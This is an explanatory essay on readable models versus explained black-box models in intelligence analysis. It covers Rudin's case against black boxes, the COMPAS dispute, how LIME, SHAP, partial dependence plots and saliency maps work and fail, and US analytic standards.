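# Interpretable Models and Explained Black Boxes in Intelligence Analysis

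## What is the difference between a model one can read and a model one has explained?

Intelligence services use computer models to sort people and cargo by risk, forecast coups and wars, search satellite images and condense text. To build most of these models, an algorithm fits a formula to many past cases with known answers, and the formula then predicts the answers for new cases. Some formulas are short enough for a person to follow. Others contain millions of numbers, or belong to a vendor who keeps them secret, so users get only an output and perhaps a separate explanation of where it came from. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations are not good enough for high-stakes decisions, which should rest on models people can follow. Other researchers accept an opaque model if someone has explained it or tested it well.

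An invented case makes the disagreement concrete. A customs intelligence unit wants to catch controlled machine parts travelling under false papers. It has a rule list, which is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case:

1. If the buyer's company is less than six months old and the goods are on an export-control list, flag the shipment.
2. Otherwise, if the declared value per kilogram is less than half the usual price for such goods, flag it.
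3. Otherwise, if the route passes through two or more free-trade zones, flag it.

Anything else goes through. For example, a crate of bearings comes in. The buyer has traded for nine years, but the declared price is a third of the usual one, so rule 2 flags the crate. The analyst can see why it was flagged, and she can work out without a computer what would clear it. If a clerk typed 300 kilograms instead of 100, the price is normal at the correct weight and rule 2 no longer applies. Since the route has only one free-trade zone, the crate then goes through.

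Now the unit runs the same crate through a different model, the average of 500 decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) over 200 columns of shipping data. The crate scores 0.87 and gets a flag. A separate program attaches a list of "important features": declared value per kilogram, route, age of the buyer's company. The list has no threshold, although it looks much like rule 2 on the screen. The analyst cannot tell whether the low price mattered on its own or only together with the route, or whether correcting the weight would clear the crate. She could rerun the model with the right weight, which would settle the matter for this crate but not for the next one. Worse, the trees may have relied mostly on the identity of the freight forwarder, whose past customers tended to declare low prices, while the explaining program attributed the score to the price.

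The rule list is an interpretable model, which means its designers constrained it so that a person can follow how the inputs produce the output. ("Transparent model" means the same thing here.) The 500 trees are a black box because they are too complicated for a person to follow. A simple model can also be a black box if it is secret, as those same three rules would be if a vendor sold them to the unit sealed inside a program. The list of important features is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. LIME and SHAP are the best-known such methods. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It is the first thing to check about the feature list, but the rule list needs no such check because it is its own explanation.

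### Degrees of transparency

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the same distinction in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). Transparency concerns how a model works, and a post-hoc explanation concerns what else one can learn from it. Lipton then divided transparency into several kinds.

A model is readable in the strictest sense, which Lipton calls simulatability, if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The three rules easily meet this standard. Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, number and step must have a plain meaning of its own, even if there are too many to hold in mind at once. A points table with eighty rows could be decomposable without being simulatable. A model with a column called "network score 14", computed by some other program, would not be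 decomposable, however short it was. Algorithmic transparency concerns how the model is trained. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, one can prove that training will reach a single solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks on new problems.

No family of models is therefore inherently readable. A rule list with 900 rules, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a small neural network. The size of a model also differs from the number of steps it uses to decide one case. A tree can have thousands of branches while any single case passes through ten of them, so an analyst could check one flag in a minute without understanding the whole tree. That may be enough to review the flag, but the official who has to approve the system needs to understand the whole.

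Readable parts of a model can also mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads that weight correctly would still be wrong to treat its sign as a causal fact.

Still, reading a model can reveal problems that testing misses. Lipton cites a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. This pattern was correct in the historical data, so it would have improved the model's score on more of the same data. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first might have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. A model of attacks on embassies could go wrong in the same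 way if the most threatened embassies had also had the most guards.

Lipton sees value in post-hoc explanation. It lets people keep an accurate opaque model and interpret it afterwards, and a model that points to similar past cases can help a decision-maker without revealing how it works. It is also the only kind of interpretability that people have, since the way a person makes a decision may differ from the way they explain it. An analyst who writes down why she expects a coup is offering a post-hoc explanation of a black box, and intelligence services have always worked with such explanations.

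### What an analyst needs from an explanation

A model's readability also depends on the reader. Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021), in a report for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, treat explanation as a process in which two parties establish and maintain common ground. The two parties have to agree on which features of a situation to attend to and why those features are relevant. The report describes three levels of relevance. A "cluster" is a group of features that typically occur together, a "belief" is a reason why they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and ties it to action.

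In the customs case, the cluster is that low prices and roundabout routes appear together in past smuggling. The belief might be that front companies understate values to avoid attention. The policy is to open the crate. The three rules include the cluster and the policy but not the belief. An experienced customs officer supplies the belief without noticing, but a data scientist new to the unit may not be able to, and will find the rules easy to read without understanding the reason for them.

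Under CREST's guidelines, explanations should include the relevant causes and features, suit their audience, involve the person who receives them and, where necessary, give that person something to act on. A rule list is not automatically better by this standard, because although it is completely faithful, it contains no information about causes. It does allow interaction, since the analyst can change an input and work out the result herself. The guidelines come from a conceptual framework, not a trial, so they are best used as a checklist.

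Justin Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, warns in *Judgment Under Tempo* (2026) that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. Edmondson is writing about analytic software in general, but the warning would apply to an analyst who accepts a three-line rule because it is short.

### Measuring whether a model is right

A model can be fully readable and still be wrong. Suppose the customs unit opens 1,000 crates and finds smuggled parts in 50, and the model had flagged 100 of the crates, 40 of them correctly. The base rate, the share of all crates that contain smuggled parts, is 5 percent. The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 40 percent. Its false-alarm rate, the share of crates without smuggled parts that it flags, is 60 out of 950, or about 6 percent.

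People often confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets that get flagged, with the share of flags that are wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 6 percent, most of the flags were still wrong. The gap between the two figures widens as the target becomes rarer.

Precision and the false-alarm rate both change when the unit changes the score at which it flags a crate. AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on that choice. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen smuggling crate a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC measures only the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a crate that scored 0.8 would now score 0.4.

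A model is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 70 percent of the crates that score 0.7 hold contraband. A model can rank crates very well and still be badly calibrated. Good calibration doesn't make a model useful either. Since 5 percent of the crates in this example hold contraband, a model that scores every crate 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one crate from another.

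Lipton adds that accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that decisions will be acceptable in other respects, such as whether they discriminate by race. All of these measures also require someone to learn the truth afterwards, as customs officers can by opening a crate. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes how much harder it was to measure whether AI helped intelligence analysts. One rarely knows what would have happened under a different decision, few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests, and there may be too little data for statistical significance.

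### What a US intelligence judgment must carry

In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standard for written analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued the present text as *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has since made technical amendments. The government's page on the *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the latest approval. That version appears to be in force in late 2026, although ODNI's archived list of *Intelligence Community Directives* carries a notice that all such policies are under review. Under the directive, analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, including the possibility of deception. They must state how likely an event is in fixed terms ("likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95) and must not state their confidence in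 the evidence in the same sentence. They must separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. They must also assess plausible alternatives, name signs that would change the judgment, argue clearly, and include contrary evidence. Other standards cover relevance to the customer, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy and visual material.

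A model's output meets little of this by itself. The crate's score of 0.87 falls in the band for "very likely", but an analyst may use that phrase only if the model is well calibrated, which a high AUC does not show. The rule list makes its method and assumptions clearer than the feature list does, since anyone can see that rule 2 depends on a correct table of usual prices. Neither list contains an alternative hypothesis, such as an honest exporter clearing old stock, so the analyst has to supply one.

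ODNI has tied its rules on AI to these standards. Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that staff can comply with Directive 203. Staff remain responsible for the analysis and must be able to review, challenge and reject what the AI produces. The policy section calls for audits, testing and traceable data but not for a readable model, which seems to leave room for a black box with good records. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that Directive 203 itself should cover the data that goes into an AI system, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing one model over another.

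### The kinds of material

In *AI and expertise* (2026), a US counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they cannot be everywhere themselves. Officers recruit sources, photograph missile sites and intercept plotters' messages for them. The information they collect reaches a model in very different forms, and the form largely determines whether anyone could read the model.

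| Material | Typical task | What a reader would have to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Tables: travel records, customs declarations, counts of past conflicts | Score a person or cargo; forecast a coup | Columns with stated meanings, and the weight on each |
| Imagery | Find missile launchers; count aircraft | Millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone |
| Signals: radio emissions, call records | Identify a transmitter; map who talks to whom | Waveforms, or quantities that engineers derive from them |
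| Text | Search, translate, summarise, gauge sentiment | Words whose meaning shifts with context |
| An analyst's own reasoning | Weigh hypotheses about a government's intentions | Propositions, evidence and the links between them |

The customs case was easy to write as three rules because its data were tabular, and each column had a stated meaning. A rule that begins "if pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.6" is short but meaningless to a reader, so a readable image model needs an intermediate step that identifies things people can name, such as a wheel or a launch rail. Among signals data, call records are already a table, while a raw radio waveform is closer to an image.

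Dstl, the British laboratory, makes another distinction, separate from those in the table, between puzzles and mysteries. "Where will the enemy attack?" is a puzzle because more information can produce an answer that someone can check. A country's foreign policy in ten years' time is a mystery, rooted in human behaviour, and analysts can only predict it. A long record of tested performance on puzzles might make up for a model nobody can read. Such a record barely exists for mysteries, so analysts have to rely more on the visible argument.

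Outsiders know only roughly which of these tasks agencies now hand to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International focused on Britain and drew on leaks, procurement notices and public statements. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets, almost entirely in secret. In the United States, agencies are under pressure to move quickly. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach. Sentiment analysis usually starts from text, where readable models are hard to find. Maps of relationships and predictions of movement often start from tables of calls, payments and border crossings, where an agency can still choose between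 a model it can read and one it must have explained.

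## Why do some researchers reject black boxes for high-stakes decisions?

Rudin makes the best-known argument for choosing interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, final version 2019). Her high-stakes decisions include bail, parole and medical treatment. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, contrasts them with the problems on which machine learning developed, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. A misplaced advertisement does little harm, but one false alarm or one miss may be too many when a court is deciding whether to release a prisoner. The same is true of much intelligence work.

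Her argument has five premises: readable models are often just as accurate, explanations of black boxes do not match what the models compute, many explanations give too little detail to be useful, people cannot easily combine a black box's output with facts the model lacks, and complicated inputs make mistakes more likely. Some of these premises are stronger in intelligence work than others.

### Accuracy and readability

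Rudin argues that on well-prepared tabular data with meaningful columns, a rule list or a simple weighted sum often predicts about as well as a deep neural network. Many people assume that complicated models predict better, and that insisting on a readable model therefore means accepting more errors. She calls this a myth, at least as a general rule for this kind of data.

Some of Rudin's evidence comes from New York City's electricity grid, where she helped to predict failures. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from reading a model, finding errors in the data, correcting them and refitting the model. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group instead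 entered a readable model, which won a prize, and she reports that the black boxes predicted no better.

Rudin also has a theory of why this should happen. When data is limited, many different kinds of models will score about equally well. She calls this collection the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that a person can understand. But this isn't guaranteed, and finding such a model can require a difficult search.

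As an example of the opposite belief, Rudin points to a chart in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The chart showed performance falling as explainability rose, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. It also assumed a fixed dataset, which rules out the kind of improvement she saw in New York.

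DARPA's managers seem not to have regarded the chart as a measurement. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha printed a version and called it "notional". But DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It also invited proposals for interpretable models, citing rule lists that Rudin had helped to develop, "even if their performance is less than optimal". DARPA was therefore willing to fund readable models but assumed that they would be less accurate, which Rudin disputes. The dispute matters for intelligence analysis because the call for proposals gave, as its first example of a user, an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has recommended some activity for investigation.

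Rudin claims that the trade-off is not inevitable, so it can still appear in particular cases. For example, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly concludes that people should test the accuracy of readable models rather than assume it.

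### Explanations that do not match the model

Rudin argues that if an explanation reproduced everything a black box computes, it would be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which one.

For rare targets, 90 percent agreement can mean even less. In the customs example, the model flagged 100 of 1,000 crates. The rule "never flag anything" would agree with the model on the other 900, reaching 90 percent agreement without explaining any of the flags. An agency buying an explanation tool should ask how often the tool's explanations agree with the model on flagged cases.

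An explanation can match every output of a black box and still not show how the black box produced them, because the explanation may use different inputs. Rudin would prefer to call most of these explanations "summaries of predictions".

Rudin goes too far when she reasons that people who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the black box. They might trust it because it has done well in tests, which don't depend on the explanations. The analyst could also rerun the model with a corrected input, such as the crate's weight, and get an exact answer for that one case. Rudin objects that several changes may reverse a decision, and that nobody knows which would be easiest for the person concerned. This is a serious problem for someone refused a loan, but it matters less to an analyst checking a typing error.

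Rudin also argues that a correct explanation can contain too little information to be useful. Her example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. She shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. An imagery analyst with a saliency map would know that the network had relied on the patch containing a truck, but not why it labeled the truck a missile launcher rather than a crane.

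### The COMPAS dispute

US courts use COMPAS, a commercial system, to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to later arrests. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend.

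ProPublica then modelled the score as a weighted sum of inputs that included race, sex, age band and earlier offences. In this model, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get a higher score.

Rudin treats that model as a post-hoc explanation that went wrong. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, looked at people with no known criminal history before their first arrest, whose scores should depend on little except age. Before conversion to the 10-point scale, their scores fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. ProPublica had used three broad age bands, so its model treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike. If the Black defendants within a band were younger on average, the model would have attributed an effect of age to race. Rudin and her co-authors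 concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, beyond its links with age and criminal history, but they can't confirm this because the formula is secret.

ProPublica presented its model as a test for racial disparity, not as a copy of the formula, and the gap in false alarms does not depend on that model. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept 998 reoffenders in its data. This error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but did not change the false-alarm rates.

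As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS found in the Florida data:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Rudin and the other developers of CORELS compared its rule lists with COMPAS on data they had held back from training. The rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent.

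Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right for about 55 percent of the people in ProPublica's two-year data. The comparison is also weaker evidence against complicated models than it looks, because COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison does show that courts gained no accuracy by accepting a secret formula. For the claim about complexity, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate.

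Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that they are not recommending the three rules for courts either, and that the list's advantage is that people can see and criticise it. For instance, anyone can object that rule 1 counts against a man with no record merely because he is 19.

### Fields where outcomes are on record

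Rudin's evidence comes mainly from medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, where someone eventually records what happened, such as whether a patient recovered, police rearrested a defendant or a power cable failed. Even these records have faults, and *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) found that datasets on defendants awaiting trial can contain numerous measurement biases and errors.

Intelligence services often have much worse records of outcomes. If a customs unit opens only the crates it has flagged, its data will list every smuggler it misses as an honest trader. Coups are recorded, but they are rare. Without enough reliable records, nobody can show that a rule list and a black box are equally accurate, so an agency can't assume that Rudin's result applies to its own work.

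The same lack of known outcomes is at least as serious a problem for people who accept an opaque model because it has tested well, since those tests depend on outcomes. A rule list fitted to bad records will be as wrong as a black box fitted to them, but an experienced customs officer who reads the rules has some chance of noticing the errors.

### Facts outside the database

The COMPAS risk score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits it. Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who can't see how much age or criminal history contributed to a score can't tell how much weight to give a new fact, such as a place in a drug treatment programme. The judge can either ignore the score or more or less accept it, and accepting it means that a score meant to advise the judge determines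 the decision.

This premise is stronger in intelligence than in the courts, because analysts combine scores with outside information every day. Suppose a foreign partner service reports that the freight forwarder named on the crate's papers has worked for a sanctioned weapons programme. If the 0.87 that the 500 trees gave the crate already rests mostly on the forwarder's identity, an analyst who raises her estimate again is counting much of the same evidence twice. If it rests on the price, the report is new evidence and she should raise her estimate. She can't tell which is true from the 500 trees, but she can read the rule list and see that no rule mentions the forwarder.

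She can't tell from the list how much the report should count. A points table would help more, because she could compare the new fact with facts that already have points. Rudin and colleagues also mention limiting such adjustments, for example by letting outside facts lower a risk score but never raise it. That limit would suit few intelligence agencies, since the outside fact is often a reason to raise the score.

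### Errors in the inputs

Rudin says COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries and the errors are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries has no errors is 0.99^130, or about 27 percent. About 73 percent of forms would therefore contain at least one error.

The company, equivant, disputes the number of inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk score has "six inputs only" and that most of the questionnaire concerns defendants' needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. The two counts may be compatible, since some inputs to the formula are themselves scales built from several questions. With 26 entries, 23 percent of forms would contain an error. With six entries, 6 percent would. The three-rule list needs only age, sex and earlier offences, which lowers the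 figure to 3 percent.

A model with fewer inputs is exposed to fewer data errors, but each error can do more damage. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. Such a mistake is easier to find in a readable model, though someone still has to check. With a secret model, checking may not reveal the cause. The same researchers found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges whose COMPAS score for violence was 1, the lowest possible, and they could not tell whether a typing error or the formula was responsible.

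In intelligence, many inputs come from automatic feeds, so typing errors may matter less than errors in matching records. ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a sample of 400. An agency that links visas, payments and phone accounts across several alphabets should probably expect a higher error rate.

### When Rudin would allow a black box

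Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Part of her reasoning is that companies profit from secret models and do not suffer the consequences of a wrong prediction, so they have little reason to look for a simple model that anyone could copy. She concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) also want policy for high-risk uses to distinguish built-in explainability from explanations added afterwards, though they run a company that develops explainable models.

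The ban depends on someone finding the readable model. Outsiders could do this for COMPAS because ProPublica obtained the scores under Florida's open-records laws and published its data. They can't do it for a classified system. The reporting rule is easier to adapt, but it gives a vendor a strong incentive to build a poor readable model so that its black box looks better by comparison. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but secrecy removes most of that risk. An agency would do better to have a separate team build the readable model.

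The reporting rule is also useful where the ban has no effect. Suppose the best rule list catches 40 of the 50 smuggled crates and the 500 trees catch 43, with the same number of flags. The ban would permit the trees because they catch more. Under the reporting rule, the official who approves the system would see both numbers and have to decide whether catching three more crates is worth using a model that nobody can read.

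## How do post-hoc explanations work, and how far can they be trusted?

If the official approves the 500-tree model, the analyst still has to decide what to do with a score of 0.87 and a list of "important features". The meaning of the list depends on the program that produced it. LIME and SHAP explain a single score. A partial dependence plot describes a model's average behaviour, and saliency maps are for image models.

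### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for people who must decide whether to act on a prediction. One of the tasks they had in mind was terrorism detection. LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. For the crate, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of variants of the crate by randomly changing its price, route and other columns.
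2. Run the black box on each variant and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real crate and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few columns to the scores, choosing the numbers that make the weighted squared error smallest.

The numbers in that sum are the explanation. For text LIME deletes words instead of changing columns, and for images it greys out patches.

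A post-hoc explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned the headers of one collection of messages and would probably have failed on any other. An agency that trains a classifier on posts from a few extremist forums could easily make the same mistake, and the test scores wouldn't reveal it.

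LIME's weak point is its definition of the neighbourhood, which the textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* argues is arbitrary without prior information. Suppose someone runs LIME on the three-rule customs list. The crate's price is a third of the usual price, and rule 2 applies below half. If σ is so small that only prices very near a third count, every variant is flagged and LIME gives the price a weight of about zero. A larger σ includes variants on both sides of the threshold, so LIME gives the price a substantial weight, even though the model hasn't changed.

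Gruber explains in *LIME and Sampling* that two runs with the same σ can also give different weights, because the variants are random. An analyst can catch this by running LIME twice. To catch a bad fit, she needs the program to report how closely the weighted sum matched the black box on the variants, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend.

### SHAP

SHAP divides a score among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method from game theory, where the Shapley value splits the proceeds of a joint project among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

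φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's average score when only the features in S are known.

An example model scores crates on two yes-or-no features, low price and roundabout route. It gives a crate 0.90 if both are present and 0.15 otherwise. One crate in five has a low price, one in five has a roundabout route, and the two are unrelated. A crate arrives with both.

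| What is known about the crate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 |
| Low price | 0.30 |
| Roundabout route | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If the price comes first, it raises the average from 0.18 to 0.30, a gain of 0.12. If it comes second, it raises the average from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60. SHAP gives the price the mean of the two gains, 0.36. The route also gets 0.36, and 0.18 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.90.

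A second model adds 0.45 for a low price and 0.45 for a roundabout route. Like the first model, it has an average score of 0.18, a score of 0.90 for this crate, and SHAP values of 0.36 and 0.36. If the low price was a typing error, correcting it cuts the first model's score to 0.15 and the second's to 0.45. If the unit flags everything above 0.40, the correction clears the crate under the first model but not the second, although the two explanations were identical. The SHAP values are correct in both cases, but the analyst can't tell from them whether the crate would still be flagged at the correct price.

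Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values divide a score among features while meeting three conditions. The shares must add up to the score. A missing feature must get nothing. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same, regardless of which other features are present, its share must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) has since given a careful proof. But the theorem doesn't specify how to calculate v(S), which matters when features are correlated.

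Suppose a model uses only the freight forwarder, scoring one firm's crates 0.90 and everyone else's 0.10. In the past data, a fifth of the crates had low prices, and that firm carried exactly those crates. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) by averaging over real cases that share the known features. A low price therefore identifies the forwarder, so for one of the firm's crates SHAP splits the credit evenly and gives the price 0.32, although the model doesn't use the price. Practical programs often treat the features as independent instead. The price then correctly gets zero, but the program has to score crates that don't exist, such as the firm's crates at normal prices. A real model with 200 columns may give meaningless answers for such crates because no past case resembled them. A set of 200 columns also has more than 10^60 subsets, so programs have to sample them or exploit the structure of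 a particular kind of model.

In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) note that earlier work had produced classifiers whose SHAP scores would mislead a decision-maker. They concede that those classifiers could look artificial, and extend the criticism to models whose output can't change abruptly.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot is easier to compute. The program sets the price of every crate in the data to the same value, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model and averages the scores:

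PD(price) = (1/n) Σ f(price, other columns of crate i)

It repeats this for a range of prices and draws the curve. An official approving a whole system might find the curve more useful than explanations of single flags, because it is easy to see where the risk rises when an expert would expect it to fall.

For the first of the two models above, the average prediction is 0.30 at a low price and 0.15 at a normal one. No actual crate shows this gap of 0.15, because a low price raises the prediction by 0.75 for crates with roundabout routes and doesn't change it for the rest. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives a worse case, in which a feature raises the prediction for half the data and lowers it for the other half, so the curve is flat and the feature seems irrelevant.

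Correlated features are again a problem. To plot walking speed against height, the program sets everyone's height to two metres, including people who weigh less than 50 kilograms. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce the problem by changing a feature only slightly, around values that occur together.

### Saliency maps and untrained networks

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed how much an image model's score for a label, such as "truck", would change if each pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this quantity, the gradient, for every pixel. They dropped the sign, kept the largest value among the three colour channels, and displayed the results as an image in which brighter pixels have more influence on the score. Later methods modify this method, often to make cleaner images. Guided Backpropagation,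 for example, sets negative values to zero at each step on the way back through the network.

A clear saliency map may not accurately reflect the network it explains. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what a network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, and compared each new map with the original. The maps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps whether the network was trained or random.

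In maps from two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so someone judging by eye would have missed how much the maps had changed. But once the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

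In a second test, the same team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps that failed also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model. A map that outlines a missile launcher may therefore reflect only the edges in the image, rather than anything the model has learned about launchers.

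Later work narrowed this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images, because almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture and trained one network to label the first object and another to label the second. Guided Backpropagation passed this test by highlighting the right object for each network. An imagery unit could copy the test with pictures that contain both an aircraft and a truck.

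The problem is wider than saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead fish seemed to show responses to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a statistical correction. The paper repeats the exercise on a language network with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and finds internal activity that appears to track whether a review is positive. It also cites similar results for sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity down into meaningful parts. The statistical correction removes the simplest false findings. For the rest, the paper recommends running every explanation method on a randomised copy of the network as well, and reporting only results that go beyond those from the copy.

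*Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes networks, argues that an explanation should predict when the model will fail and which changes would alter its behaviour. An analyst can apply part of this demanding standard. If the map indicates that the network relied on the launch rail, she can blank out the rail and see whether the label changes.

### When explanations disagree

Running several explanation methods on the same prediction may not give an agency more confidence, because the methods can disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 US data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree.

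The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which five features mattered most, but that means little, since any two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10 percent of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

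Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Even in a weighted sum, the gradient for a feature is its weight, while its SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. A crate whose price equals the average gets a SHAP value of zero for price, however heavily the model weights price. The gradient measures how the score would change if the price changed, and the SHAP value measures how far the crate's actual price moved the score from the average. An analyst who knows which of these she needs can choose the method that measures it, and has no reason to average the two.

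Few practitioners seem to have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They also note that a developer can build a model so that its explanations hide what drives its output.

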